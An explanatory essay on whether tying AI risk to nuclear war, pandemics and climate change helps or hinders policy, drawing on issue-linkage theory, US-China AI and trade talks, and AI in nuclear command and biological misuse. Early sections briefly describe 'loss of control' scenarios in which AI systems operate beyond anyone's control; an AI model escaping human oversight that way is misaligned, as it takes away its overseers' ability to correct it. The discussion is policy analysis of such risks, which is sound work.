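# Does linking AI risk to other global threats help or hinder policy action?

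## What it means to link AI risk to other threats

Linking AI risk to other global threats means addressing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence together with those of nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. This happens in scientists' open letters, public campaigns, bills and talks between governments. Supporters expect it to bring in people who already take the older dangers seriously. Critics expect it to leave too little attention for each threat, or to turn political opponents of the other cause against AI safety. Few experiments have tested either expectation on AI, so much of the evidence comes from climate and nuclear politics and may not apply to AI.

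### The risk, and the policies people want

General-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, carries risks of very different sizes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Malicious use includes help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include "loss of control" scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Only some of these risks could be catastrophic. One bill in the U.S. Congress reserves the terms "global catastrophic and existential threats" for dangers that could seriously harm or destroy civilization worldwide, or lead to human extinction. Extinction risk from AI is narrower still. It is the possibility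 that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans, so an engineered virus that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an extinction.

There is no agreement on how seriously to take the extinction scenarios. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, dismisses them as "sci-fi" in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but treats that as a reason to keep monitoring. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities such scenarios require but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Many people inside the industry are more worried.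 In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This dispute is part of the appeal of linking AI risk to a threat like nuclear war, which almost everyone already accepts could happen.

The policies at stake are mostly safety laws, model testing and international limits. Bengio and colleagues found that companies still manage most risks voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal duties. They reported that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Testing in the United States also depends on companies' consent. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme to evaluate frontier models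 and give the government early access to them. Some members of the U.S. Congress have proposed a legal definition of AI security risk that covers help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber weapons, and loss of operational control.

International limits are further off. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but it does not ask for a pause. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

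### Five things that go by the name of linking

The lightest way to link AI risk to other threats is to list them together. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* listed extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports a more recent list, from a study in the medical journal *The Lancet*, which includes nuclear war and the malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to human health. People who draw up such lists are claiming that AI belongs in the same class of concern as the other threats. The threats need not be related in any other way. For example, the congressional definition of catastrophic threats includes both supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies", which have no causal connection.

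Pointing to a shared cause is bolder because it asserts that AI makes the other danger worse. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization that atomic scientists founded in 1945, spent 18 months convening roundtables on AI in nuclear, biological, cyber and military affairs. Its staff concluded from them, in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". Evidence could disprove that claim for a given danger, whereas a ranking is much harder to refute.

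Negotiators use "linkage", or "issue linkage", in a different sense, to mean making an agreement on one issue depend on what happens on another. Linkage is tactical when the issues are unrelated and a negotiator joins them only for bargaining advantage, and substantive when handling one issue changes the other. The usual example in AI is "chips for safety", a bargain in which the US would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) rejects this bargain. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks the US should consider it, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

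In this example, the United States would trade away a technology control, not action on another global threat, so the case is only a partial guide to a bargain that linked AI to, say, nuclear arms. The AI company Anthropic also argues that if Chinese models catch up with American ones, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and with less safety work. If that is right, chip controls affect safety directly, and the link is not purely tactical.

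A legislature can also link issues by putting measures on several of them into a policy package, which its members accept or reject in a single vote. The annual US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) works like this. The act for fiscal year 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to form policy on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. It also contained many provisions on nuclear weapons. Members could dispute individual clauses beforehand, but the final vote was on the whole act.

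A multi-issue agenda is another kind of link, in which one organization or movement asks its supporters to back a list of causes together. The organization connects the causes, so no single bill or treaty needs to mention both. The Federation of American Scientists is a mild case because it runs programs on climate and energy, emerging technology and global risk, and a donor attracted by one program strengthens an organization that works on all three. A protest movement with a fixed platform would demand more of its members. In a single-demand coalition, by contrast, groups that disagree on much else campaign together for one thing. *Pacing the Frontier* comes close to that, since employees of rival companies signed a single request.

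### Accepting the danger and opposing the bill

People often shift from one of these meanings to another, usually from the shared cause to the package. Suppose a senator believes that AI in early-warning and command systems makes nuclear war more likely, and she wants a rule that only humans may decide to launch. She then has to vote on a bill that combines mandatory testing of AI models with deep cuts to the nuclear arsenal. She thinks the arsenal deters attack, so she votes no, and the testing rules fail, though they would have passed on their own.

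Her position is consistent. The argument about causes persuaded her that combining AI with nuclear weapons is dangerous. Restricting either one can reduce that danger, and she would restrict the AI. A disarmament campaigner might support the same bill while having no opinion about AI.

Congress has taken a position much like hers. Its defense act for fiscal year 2025 included a statement of policy that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control, which the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* welcomed as a gain for AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that a year later Congress authorized $901 billion for defense, $8 billion more than the administration had requested, in an act that set out to protect and speed up the modernization of the nuclear arsenal. Members vote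 for defense acts for many reasons, so the two acts don't show how many members hold both views, but they do show that the views are compatible in law. Presidents Biden and Xi similarly agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear use, which GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described as a first for the two powers.

Evidence about one form of linking is therefore of little use in judging the others. A survey experiment on a list of threats measures how people respond to a message, but it cannot predict how a senator will vote on a legislative package. Similarly, the failure of a deal over chips is not evidence that an open letter would fail.

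### Three claims, and what each has to assume

Linking AI risk to another threat can broaden support only if some people care about that threat, do not yet care about AI, and find the connection credible. Their concern must then become support for a particular AI measure, and these new supporters must outnumber the people who leave because they dislike the other cause. Campaigners tend to omit this last condition, on which the senator's case depends. Linking issues in bargaining instead requires the two sides to value them differently, so that each can give up something it cares less about for something it wants more.

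The opposing claim is that linking dilutes attention. This claim assumes that some resource is scarce, but its proponents differ on which one. The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that more worry about one threat leaves less for the others. The rival finite pool of attention hypothesis holds that worry about several threats can grow at once, but attention to them cannot. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that regulators must also divide limited resources among several streams of risk, and that they already set different priorities: South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity.

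Scarcity leads to dilution, however, only if AI ends up with less of the scarce resource than it would have had alone. This condition is hard to meet for an issue with low salience, meaning one people seldom think about when they judge politics or vote. Such an issue has little attention to lose, and linking it to a more prominent issue might bring it some.

The third claim is that linking invites partisan sorting, the process by which supporters of each party come to hold their party's distinct position on an issue. For this to happen, the public must already identify the other cause with one party, and people must notice the link and take their cue from it. Opinion on AI must also not be so thoroughly sorted already that linking could not sort it further. Finally, the sorting must hinder policy in practice, as it does when a bill cannot pass without votes from both parties.

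The federation's awards are a small piece of evidence that opinion on AI has not yet split along party lines. In 2026 the federation honored two senators for leadership on AI policy, Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The awards show that AI policy has a prominent sponsor in each party, but they don't measure voters' views. Party leaders could also divide over AI even if no one linked it to another cause, so a partisan split after a linked campaign would not prove that the link caused it.

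All three claims can be true of the same campaign. A link might win over many supporters of one party, lose a few from the other, and leave AI regulation both more popular and more partisan.

### Measuring whether linking helps

Linking AI risk to other threats helps if an AI measure does better when linked than the same measure would if put forward alone. Four outcomes are concrete enough to check.

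One outcome is whether governments reach an agreement, and what it commits them to. The dialogue of September 2026 was an agreement to meet. Two months later, according to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That has more substance, but it is a principle rather than an enforceable limit. Another outcome is whether a law passes with its AI provisions intact.

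Surveys can measure how much support is gained by linking AI risk to other threats. Researchers can show one randomly chosen group a message about AI alone and another group a message that makes the link, then compare the shares that back a specific policy, such as a testing requirement. The policy has to be specific because a message can alarm people without persuading them to support it.

Polarization is the size of the gap between opposing political groups on an issue. It needs separate treatment from overall support because the two can rise or fall together. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans favor mandatory testing, and a campaign linking AI risk to other threats raises those shares to 80% and 55%. If the parties are of equal size, support among their members rises from 55% to 67.5%, while the gap widens from 10 points to 25. If a campaign instead lowered support to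 40% in both parties, the gap would disappear, but most members would no longer favor testing.

In real politics too, a measure can succeed on one outcome and fail on another. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents a bill that would halt data center construction until Congress legislates on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. The bill had nine House co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When its sponsors announced the plan in March, the Associated Press report in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, but a sign of deep concern among progressives. The bill looks like a failure if success means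 passing laws, but it may be working as a way to rally one camp. The defense act shows the opposite pattern: the Institute for Law & AI describes it as having "quietly" become one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy, but a law that passes quietly does little to build public support.

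## Trading one issue against another in international negotiations

Governments traded concessions on one issue for concessions on another long before AI was on their agenda. To get Japan to limit its textile exports, Richard Nixon's administration tied the issue to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945, and Japan conceded. Nixon wanted similar limits from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, but he refused to bring security into those talks.

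The Okinawa bargain was an exercise of power. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known proposals for linkage also involved a country trying to use its strength in one area to get its way in others. They then described a reason to link issues that doesn't depend on pressure. Countries value issues differently, so they can gain by trading, and agreements that would fail separately may succeed together. A government could in principle pay cash for what it wants, but governments are more willing to trade favors, presumably because a cash payment to a rival is hard to defend at home.

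Okinawa and textiles had nothing to do with each other, so the link was tactical. The distinction between tactical and substantive linkage goes back to Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980). Haas argued that governments come to treat two matters as one by redrawing the boundaries between issues as their knowledge and objectives change. The distinction affects how long a link lasts. A government that believes AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely has reason to discuss the two together even after a particular bargain is over, whereas one that raised AI only to get lower tariffs can drop the subject once it has them.

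James Sebenius argued in 1983 that adding an issue or a party to a negotiation can create a deal that everyone prefers to no deal, but can also destroy one that already existed. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) credits Sebenius, Tollison and Willett with pioneering the theory of issue linkage, and notes that they already stressed the extra cost of bargaining over several issues at once.

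### A deal that works only as a pair

In a hypothetical case, state A leads the world in AI and worries about accidents. State B is catching up and would lose some growth if both states accepted a limit on training the largest models. The limit is worth +5 to A and −2 to B, so B refuses it. Under a separate proposal, A would pay for vaccine plants and disease monitoring in B's region. That is worth −2 to A and +4 to B, so A refuses it. The two proposals together are worth +3 to A and +2 to B, so both states should sign.

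If A valued the AI limit at only +1, the combined deal would leave A at −1, and A would not sign. Linking issues therefore can't produce agreement on an AI limit that no government wants very much.

Linking the two issues can also be wasteful. If B had valued the AI limit at +1 instead of −2, it would have accepted the limit without the vaccine money. A's offer would then have done nothing for AI safety, though the vaccine plants may well be worth building.

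### How the deal comes apart

So far each state has been a single decision-maker, but in reality A's president needs a legislature to approve the money. Suppose the bloc with the deciding votes has doubts about AI risk and values the limit at +1, but dislikes the vaccine spending as much as the president does, at −2. The package is worth −1 to the bloc, so it votes no, although it would have voted for the AI limit alone. The senator in the previous section had the same preference, but here B would have rejected the AI limit alone.

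Linking issues can also help governments get past domestic groups that block agreements, as protected farmers have long done in trade talks. Christina Davis studied US negotiations on farm trade with Japan and with the European Union and its predecessor from 1970 to 1999. She found that both opened their farm markets further when the institutional setting tied agriculture to industrial goods, which gave industrial exporters a reason to push for a farm deal. Davis inferred linkage from the setting of the talks, not from individual offers, so her evidence is indirect. In AI negotiations, makers of vaccines might play the exporters' role by lobbying for the invented deal, but a link between AI limits and nuclear arms cuts has no equally obvious commercial beneficiary.

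Adding a party can also make a deal harder to reach. Say the AI limit is useless unless state C joins, because C also has large data centers, and C expects to lose 3 by joining and has no interest in the vaccine plan. The three states still gain 2 in total (3 + 2 − 3). If they can compensate one another, A might give C a concession worth 2 and B one worth 1.5, which leaves A with +1 and the other two with +0.5 each. But this takes another round of bargaining, and A and B would each like the other to make the concessions. If C expected to lose 6, the total would be −1 and no division of the gains could satisfy all three. Dozens of governments attend AI summits, so this problem arises there many times over.

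A deal that would benefit both sides can still fail because neither trusts the other. Suppose each state loses what it concedes even if the other breaks its promise. B's expected gain is then 4 times the probability that A pays, minus 2, so B should refuse unless it thinks A is more likely than not to pay. If B puts that probability at 40%, it expects to lose 0.4. A should likewise refuse if it thinks B is less than 40% likely to comply with the AI limit. Barack Obama's administration faced a similar problem when it tried to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay. It was willing to discuss money for Yemen in return for taking detainees, but Yemen could not promise to hold them for more than a few weeks.

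James Morrow argued in 1992 that even proposing to link issues can backfire, because the other side may read the proposal as a sign of weakness and hold out for more.

### Making the promise hold

Even after signing an agreement, each government may do better by cheating. Giovanni Maggi's 2016 survey of the theory distinguishes three uses of linkage. In negotiation, governments agree on one issue only if they also agree on another. In participation, they use benefits or penalties on one issue to get a country to join an agreement on another. In enforcement, they respond to a violation on one issue with punishment on another.

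Enforcement linkage can be worked out with a standard model of repeated dealings. Suppose that two governments cooperate in every period, and that cooperation ends for good if either cheats. The cheater gains once, and then loses the value of cooperating in every later period. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. The period after that gets d², and so on, and the sum d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d). Cooperation therefore holds if

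gain from cheating ≤ d/(1 − d) × value of cooperating per period.

With d = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5. The figures below are again invented.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value per period | Value × 1.5 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI limits alone | 10 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Valuable trade pact alone | 2 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| AI limits joined to valuable trade pact | 12 | 12 | 18 | Yes |
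| Minor fisheries pact alone | 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| AI limits joined to minor fisheries pact | 12 | 6 | 9 | No |

Linking two issues moves enforcement power from one to the other without adding to the total. For the AI limits, the loss that deters cheating is 4 less than the temptation to cheat. For the trade pact, the loss is 12 and the temptation only 2, which leaves a surplus of 10. Linking the two lets the governments use that surplus to enforce the AI limits. The fisheries pact has a surplus of only 1, so if it is linked to the AI limits, both fail, even though the fisheries pact would have survived alone.

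Linkage also makes the trade pact less secure. If the governments become less patient and d drops to 0.5, the multiplier falls to 1. Breaking the joint agreement then brings a gain of 12 and a loss of 12, and at any lower d the agreement fails. On its own, the trade pact would still have been secure at 0.5, with a loss of 8 against a gain of 2. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) reaches a similar result in a model of many countries bargaining over trade and pollution. Requiring agreements to cover both issues sometimes helps or makes no difference, but it can make an otherwise workable agreement among all the countries unstable.

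Governments can go further and put two issues under one permanent regime, with shared rules and institutions. Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen argued in 2012 that whether they should do so depends on spillovers. Governments have reason to join the regimes when progress on one issue damages the other, because they can then deal with the damage in one place. If progress on one helps the other, they can leave the regimes apart and still benefit. The ozone treaty illustrates the first case. Manufacturers replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the ozone treaty itself to phase them down.

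On Johnson and Urpelainen's reasoning, the fact that safer AI would also lower the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is a poor argument for a combined treaty, because that benefit would arrive without one. Campaigners often cite it as a reason to handle the dangers together. On the same reasoning, the case for a combined treaty is stronger where the aims conflict. For example, two governments that exchange tests of whether an AI model can help design a pathogen may also pass on hints about how to do it, in which case the people responsible for AI safety and for biosecurity need to decide together.

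### Evidence from alliance treaties

For a long time scholars had case studies of linkage but almost no systematic evidence that it worked. One obstacle was that failed talks leave no treaty for archives and databases to record. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore searched diplomatic histories for European alliance negotiations that had failed. His full dataset covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not. He then looked for offers of trade cooperation or aid, which are clear cases of linkage because governments usually negotiate alliances and trade separately.

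Between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points, compared with similar negotiations without one. Historians may not have recorded some offers made in failed talks, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the data was 23 points.

Both figures rest on very few cases. Across all 308 negotiations, the histories and treaties record only 20 offers of economic linkage, 12 of them about trade. Governments may also have added trade terms to alliances that were already going well, and matching on observable features can't rule that out. Still, an effect of 23 points would be large, and the rarity of the offers suggests that linkage is hard to use, since negotiators would presumably offer it more often otherwise.

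The same method gives the opposite result for 1815 to 1859, when offers of trade cooperation were associated with a 51-percentage-point drop in the chance of agreement. Poast urged great caution about this result because the sample was so small, but he had a plausible explanation for it. Free-trade agreements became an accepted part of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Until then, many governments suspected that free trade mainly served British interests, so adding it to a deal could make the deal less attractive. In 1816, for example, Britain offered to help Spain against rebellions in its colonies on the condition that Spain open them to trade, and Spain refused.

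Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested whether states keep such promises by studying the alliances of buffer states, which lie between two rivals. These alliances are a hard test because buffer states are so prone to invasion that allies hesitate to stand by them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those with alliances without them or no alliance at all, and their allies took advantage of them less often.

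None of this evidence concerns AI. Poast argues that if linkage works for alliances, where survival is at stake, it should also work for less important matters. That is reasonable for a fisheries treaty, but it applies less well to limits on AI, because a laboratory that trains a forbidden model may be harder to notice than an ally that fails to send troops.

### Russia's price for Kyoto, and China's suspension of climate talks

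The clearest modern success of linkage on a global threat is probably the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialized countries. To take effect, it needed ratification by industrialized countries that together had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, pulled out in 2001, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the European Union's agreement. In May 2004 the two agreed on terms for Russia's entry, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility would help Russia's position on Kyoto. Russia ratified the treaty in November, and it took effect in February 2005.

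The EU got Russia to join a treaty that required little of Russia. Russian industry had shrunk so much in the 1990s that the country's emissions were far below its Kyoto limit, so it had no cuts to make and could hope to sell its spare allowances. Russia didn't enter the WTO until August 2012, and by then it had declined to take on a new limit for the treaty's next period. The bargain therefore brought a decisive country into the agreement without changing what it did about its emissions. An AI treaty might similarly use trade terms to recruit a reluctant state with large data centers, but Kyoto offers no evidence that such terms would persuade that state to give up something valuable.

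Climate diplomacy also provides the standard example of how a dispute over one issue can halt cooperation on another. On August 5, 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China canceled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation with the United States in five areas, including climate change. China was protesting the visit and did not accuse the United States of breaking any climate promise. Formal climate talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November.

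The US climate envoy, John Kerry, had tried to keep climate talks separate from the country's other disputes with China. But China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told him in 2021 that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the relationship around it was turning into a desert. Either government can link issues even if the other objects, so advocates who would rather keep AI talks separate from trade and Taiwan may not have the choice.

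### Chips, gallium and an AI dialogue

AI talks between the United States and China have developed within their trade negotiations. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. Four months later, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they had signed nothing and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country. In September, the two countries' teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

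The Washington summit later that month produced what China called an eight-point consensus. *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026) reports that it included $30 billion of reciprocal tariff reductions, a trade council and the AI dialogue, and that it followed a two-month extension of the countries' trade truce. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

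Announcing several measures at one summit links them less strongly than making one depend on another. Events in November tested which kind of link the US and China had made. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes a rule aimed at data centers that supply "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule would cover Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in reply.

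In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment, in retaliation for earlier chip controls. It suspended the ban under the truce of late 2025, but could have retaliated again by letting the suspension expire in November 2026. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) puts China's share of the world's primary low-purity gallium at 99%, and credits its mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. This is tactical linkage at its most effective, although chips and gallium are somewhat related.

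On November 24, China extended its suspension of export controls on strategic metals but kept its separate ban on exports to US military users. The suspension now runs until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, as summarized in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), included a promise of more cooperation on AI. However, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

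Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. China did the opposite with climate in 2022. This doesn't mean that China has adopted a principle of keeping AI safety separate. Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and other parts of the truce expire on January 10, so China might have acted differently at another time.

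The episode also shows why China might doubt an American promise to relax chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rule broke understandings the two presidents had reached. Trump's officials disagreed about chip sales, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said American agencies have "different practices". In the invented deal, the president of A may want to keep his promise, but his departments may prevent it.

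### Whether AI limits can be traded

The commitments that the United States and China have made on AI so far require little of either country. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries would use their dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, while continuing to compete. Like the 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, these steps need little verification. A limit on how powerful a model a country may train, by contrast, fits badly into a trade between issues for several reasons.

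The worst problem is delay in detecting cheating. In the enforcement example, each government noticed cheating at once. Suppose instead that a state can break the AI limits for two periods before anyone finds out. It gains 10 now and another 10 in the next period, which at d = 0.6 is worth 6 today, for a total of 16. Its punishment starts one period later, so the loss of both agreements is worth 10.8 today instead of 18. Because the gain now exceeds the loss, the link to the valuable trade pact no longer holds the AI limits in place, as it comfortably did before, and the trade pact is lost as well.

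Inspectors could shorten the delay, but even the most visible part of AI development, its hardware, is hard to count. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the November rule that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centers abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. A count of only the chips legally shipped to China would have missed well over a third of the total. Tariffs and gallium shipments, by contrast, show up in customs data. If one country cut tariffs in exchange for another's limits on AI, everyone could see the tariff cuts, but the first country would largely have to trust that the second was keeping to the limits.

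Governments may also discount the future more heavily for AI than for trade. The threat of punishment works only if the cheater expects to be vulnerable to it later. If a government thought a secret lead in AI would soon make it safe from its rival's retaliation, it would care little about losing a trade pact, and no feasible link would deter it. Whether such a lead is possible is disputed, but believing that it is would be enough for a government to break the deal.

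Finally, the two sides have to want different things. The chips-for-safety idea assumes that the United States cares more about safety and China more about chips. If both care most about staying ahead, each will see an AI limit mainly as a constraint on itself, and they will have much less to trade.

Some versions of the bargain avoid part of this problem. The United States can't recall chips once they have shipped, so if it traded them for safety measures, it would have to deliver them before knowing whether China would comply. But a supplier can cut off rented computing power as soon as it finds a violation. If the United States ever wants to offer China something in exchange for AI safety measures, access to data centers outside China would be a better offer than chips, but the US rule issued in November has just restricted that access.

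The governments could also divide the limits into small steps, much as they have been renewing their truce two months at a time. If that cut the gain from cheating in any one period from 10 to 5, and the limits kept their value of 4, they would hold without any link as long as each side noticed cheating at once, because a cheater would gain 5 and lose 6. With the two-period delay, the limits would fail on their own, because a cheater would gain 8 and lose only 3.6. They would still hold if joined to the trade pact, because a state that cheated on AI for both periods and on trade in the second would gain 9.2 and lose 10.8.

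## When AI makes another danger worse: nuclear and biological weapons

A shared-cause link rests on the claim that AI makes another catastrophe more likely or more severe, so that one measure can reduce both dangers. Its appeal is that governments can sometimes limit AI without a bargain. For example, a state that fears an accidental nuclear war has its own reasons to keep faulty software away from its missiles, whatever its rivals do. If the claim is right, negotiators who join the two issues are making a substantive linkage rather than a tactical one.

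Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is different from claiming that AI makes nuclear war more likely. The comparison means only that the two have features in common, such as destructive power or an arms race, and doesn't imply that either affects the other. AI can also raise the risk of nuclear war without resembling a nuclear weapon, as an image-recognition program would if it mistook a weather pattern for a missile launch.

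### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Nuclear command, control and communications systems let a government detect an attack, plan a response and send orders to its forces. Early-warning systems gave false alarms long before AI. In September 1983 the Soviet system reported five American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. AI might catch such errors by comparing data from more sensors. But it learns from examples, and no country has data from a real nuclear missile attack. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that a system that does well in simulations may therefore perform poorly in actual operations.

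More accurate warning software could even raise the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system produces 100 false alarms over a very long period and leaders act on 1% of them, causing one mistaken launch. A new AI system cuts the false alarms to 10, but because it is rarely wrong, leaders come to trust it and act on 20% of them, causing two mistaken launches. Testing the software alone would not reveal this problem, because the danger also depends on how skeptical its users remain.

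Decision support, meaning software that summarizes a crisis and suggests responses, has the same weakness. RSIS points out that people under pressure may rely too much on a machine's advice because it looks more objective than a colleague's. An adversary could also tamper with the data a system learns from so that it ignores certain threats. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that former military officials and others worry that corrupted data could lead to hasty or misguided launch decisions. A human would still give the order in such a case.

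Leaders already have little time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it and briefing the president use up part of that. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the Mexican disarmament diplomat Braulio Fausto warned at a forum in November 2026 that AI's speed could leave even less time for deliberation. Faster analysis could also give leaders the facts sooner and leave them more time to think, and Fausto acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately. The danger is greatest when both sides speed up, because a government that expects its rival to decide quickly has a reason to decide even faster.

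AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war from outside the command system. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. Many of them are on submarines and mobile launchers because these are hard to find, but AI could help locate them by sifting satellite images and sonar recordings. An attacker probably couldn't find enough of them at once, since a few surviving submarines could destroy dozens of cities. But fear of such an attack might be enough to make a government keep its missiles on higher alert, or let junior commanders launch them if they lost contact with the capital.

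No single rule covers all of these risks. Requiring a human decision to launch rules out a fully automatic launch, but it does little to stop a president from giving the order on bad advice and nothing to stop militaries from using AI to find submarines.

### The concern about biological misuse

Much of the worry about AI and biological weapons concerns people outside government. Few people have the expertise to make a dangerous pathogen, and an AI model that supplied some of that expertise could enable more people to make one. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The companies did not show that a novice could succeed with a model's help, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

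Policy can target the AI or the supplies an attacker would need. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and protect them from theft. Governments can require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers' orders, which would also help against an attacker who never used AI. Presidents of both parties have supported screening. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI started work on a screening framework. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his own AI plan, released six months later, also called for screening.

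### From one sentence in Lima to a vote at the UN

The best-known result of linking AI to nuclear risk is Biden and Xi's agreement in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was about to give that decision to a machine. According to The Edge Singapore, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the statement acknowledged that the two nuclear powers were also leaders in AI, and he called the principle "a good place to start".

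Two months earlier, China had not signed a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The Seoul text asked for human control and involvement in all actions that inform or carry out a decision on nuclear use, which would include the analysis a leader receives before deciding. The sentence that China accepted in Lima covers only the decision. The broader wording may not explain China's refusal, though, since the Seoul document also dealt with many other military uses of AI.

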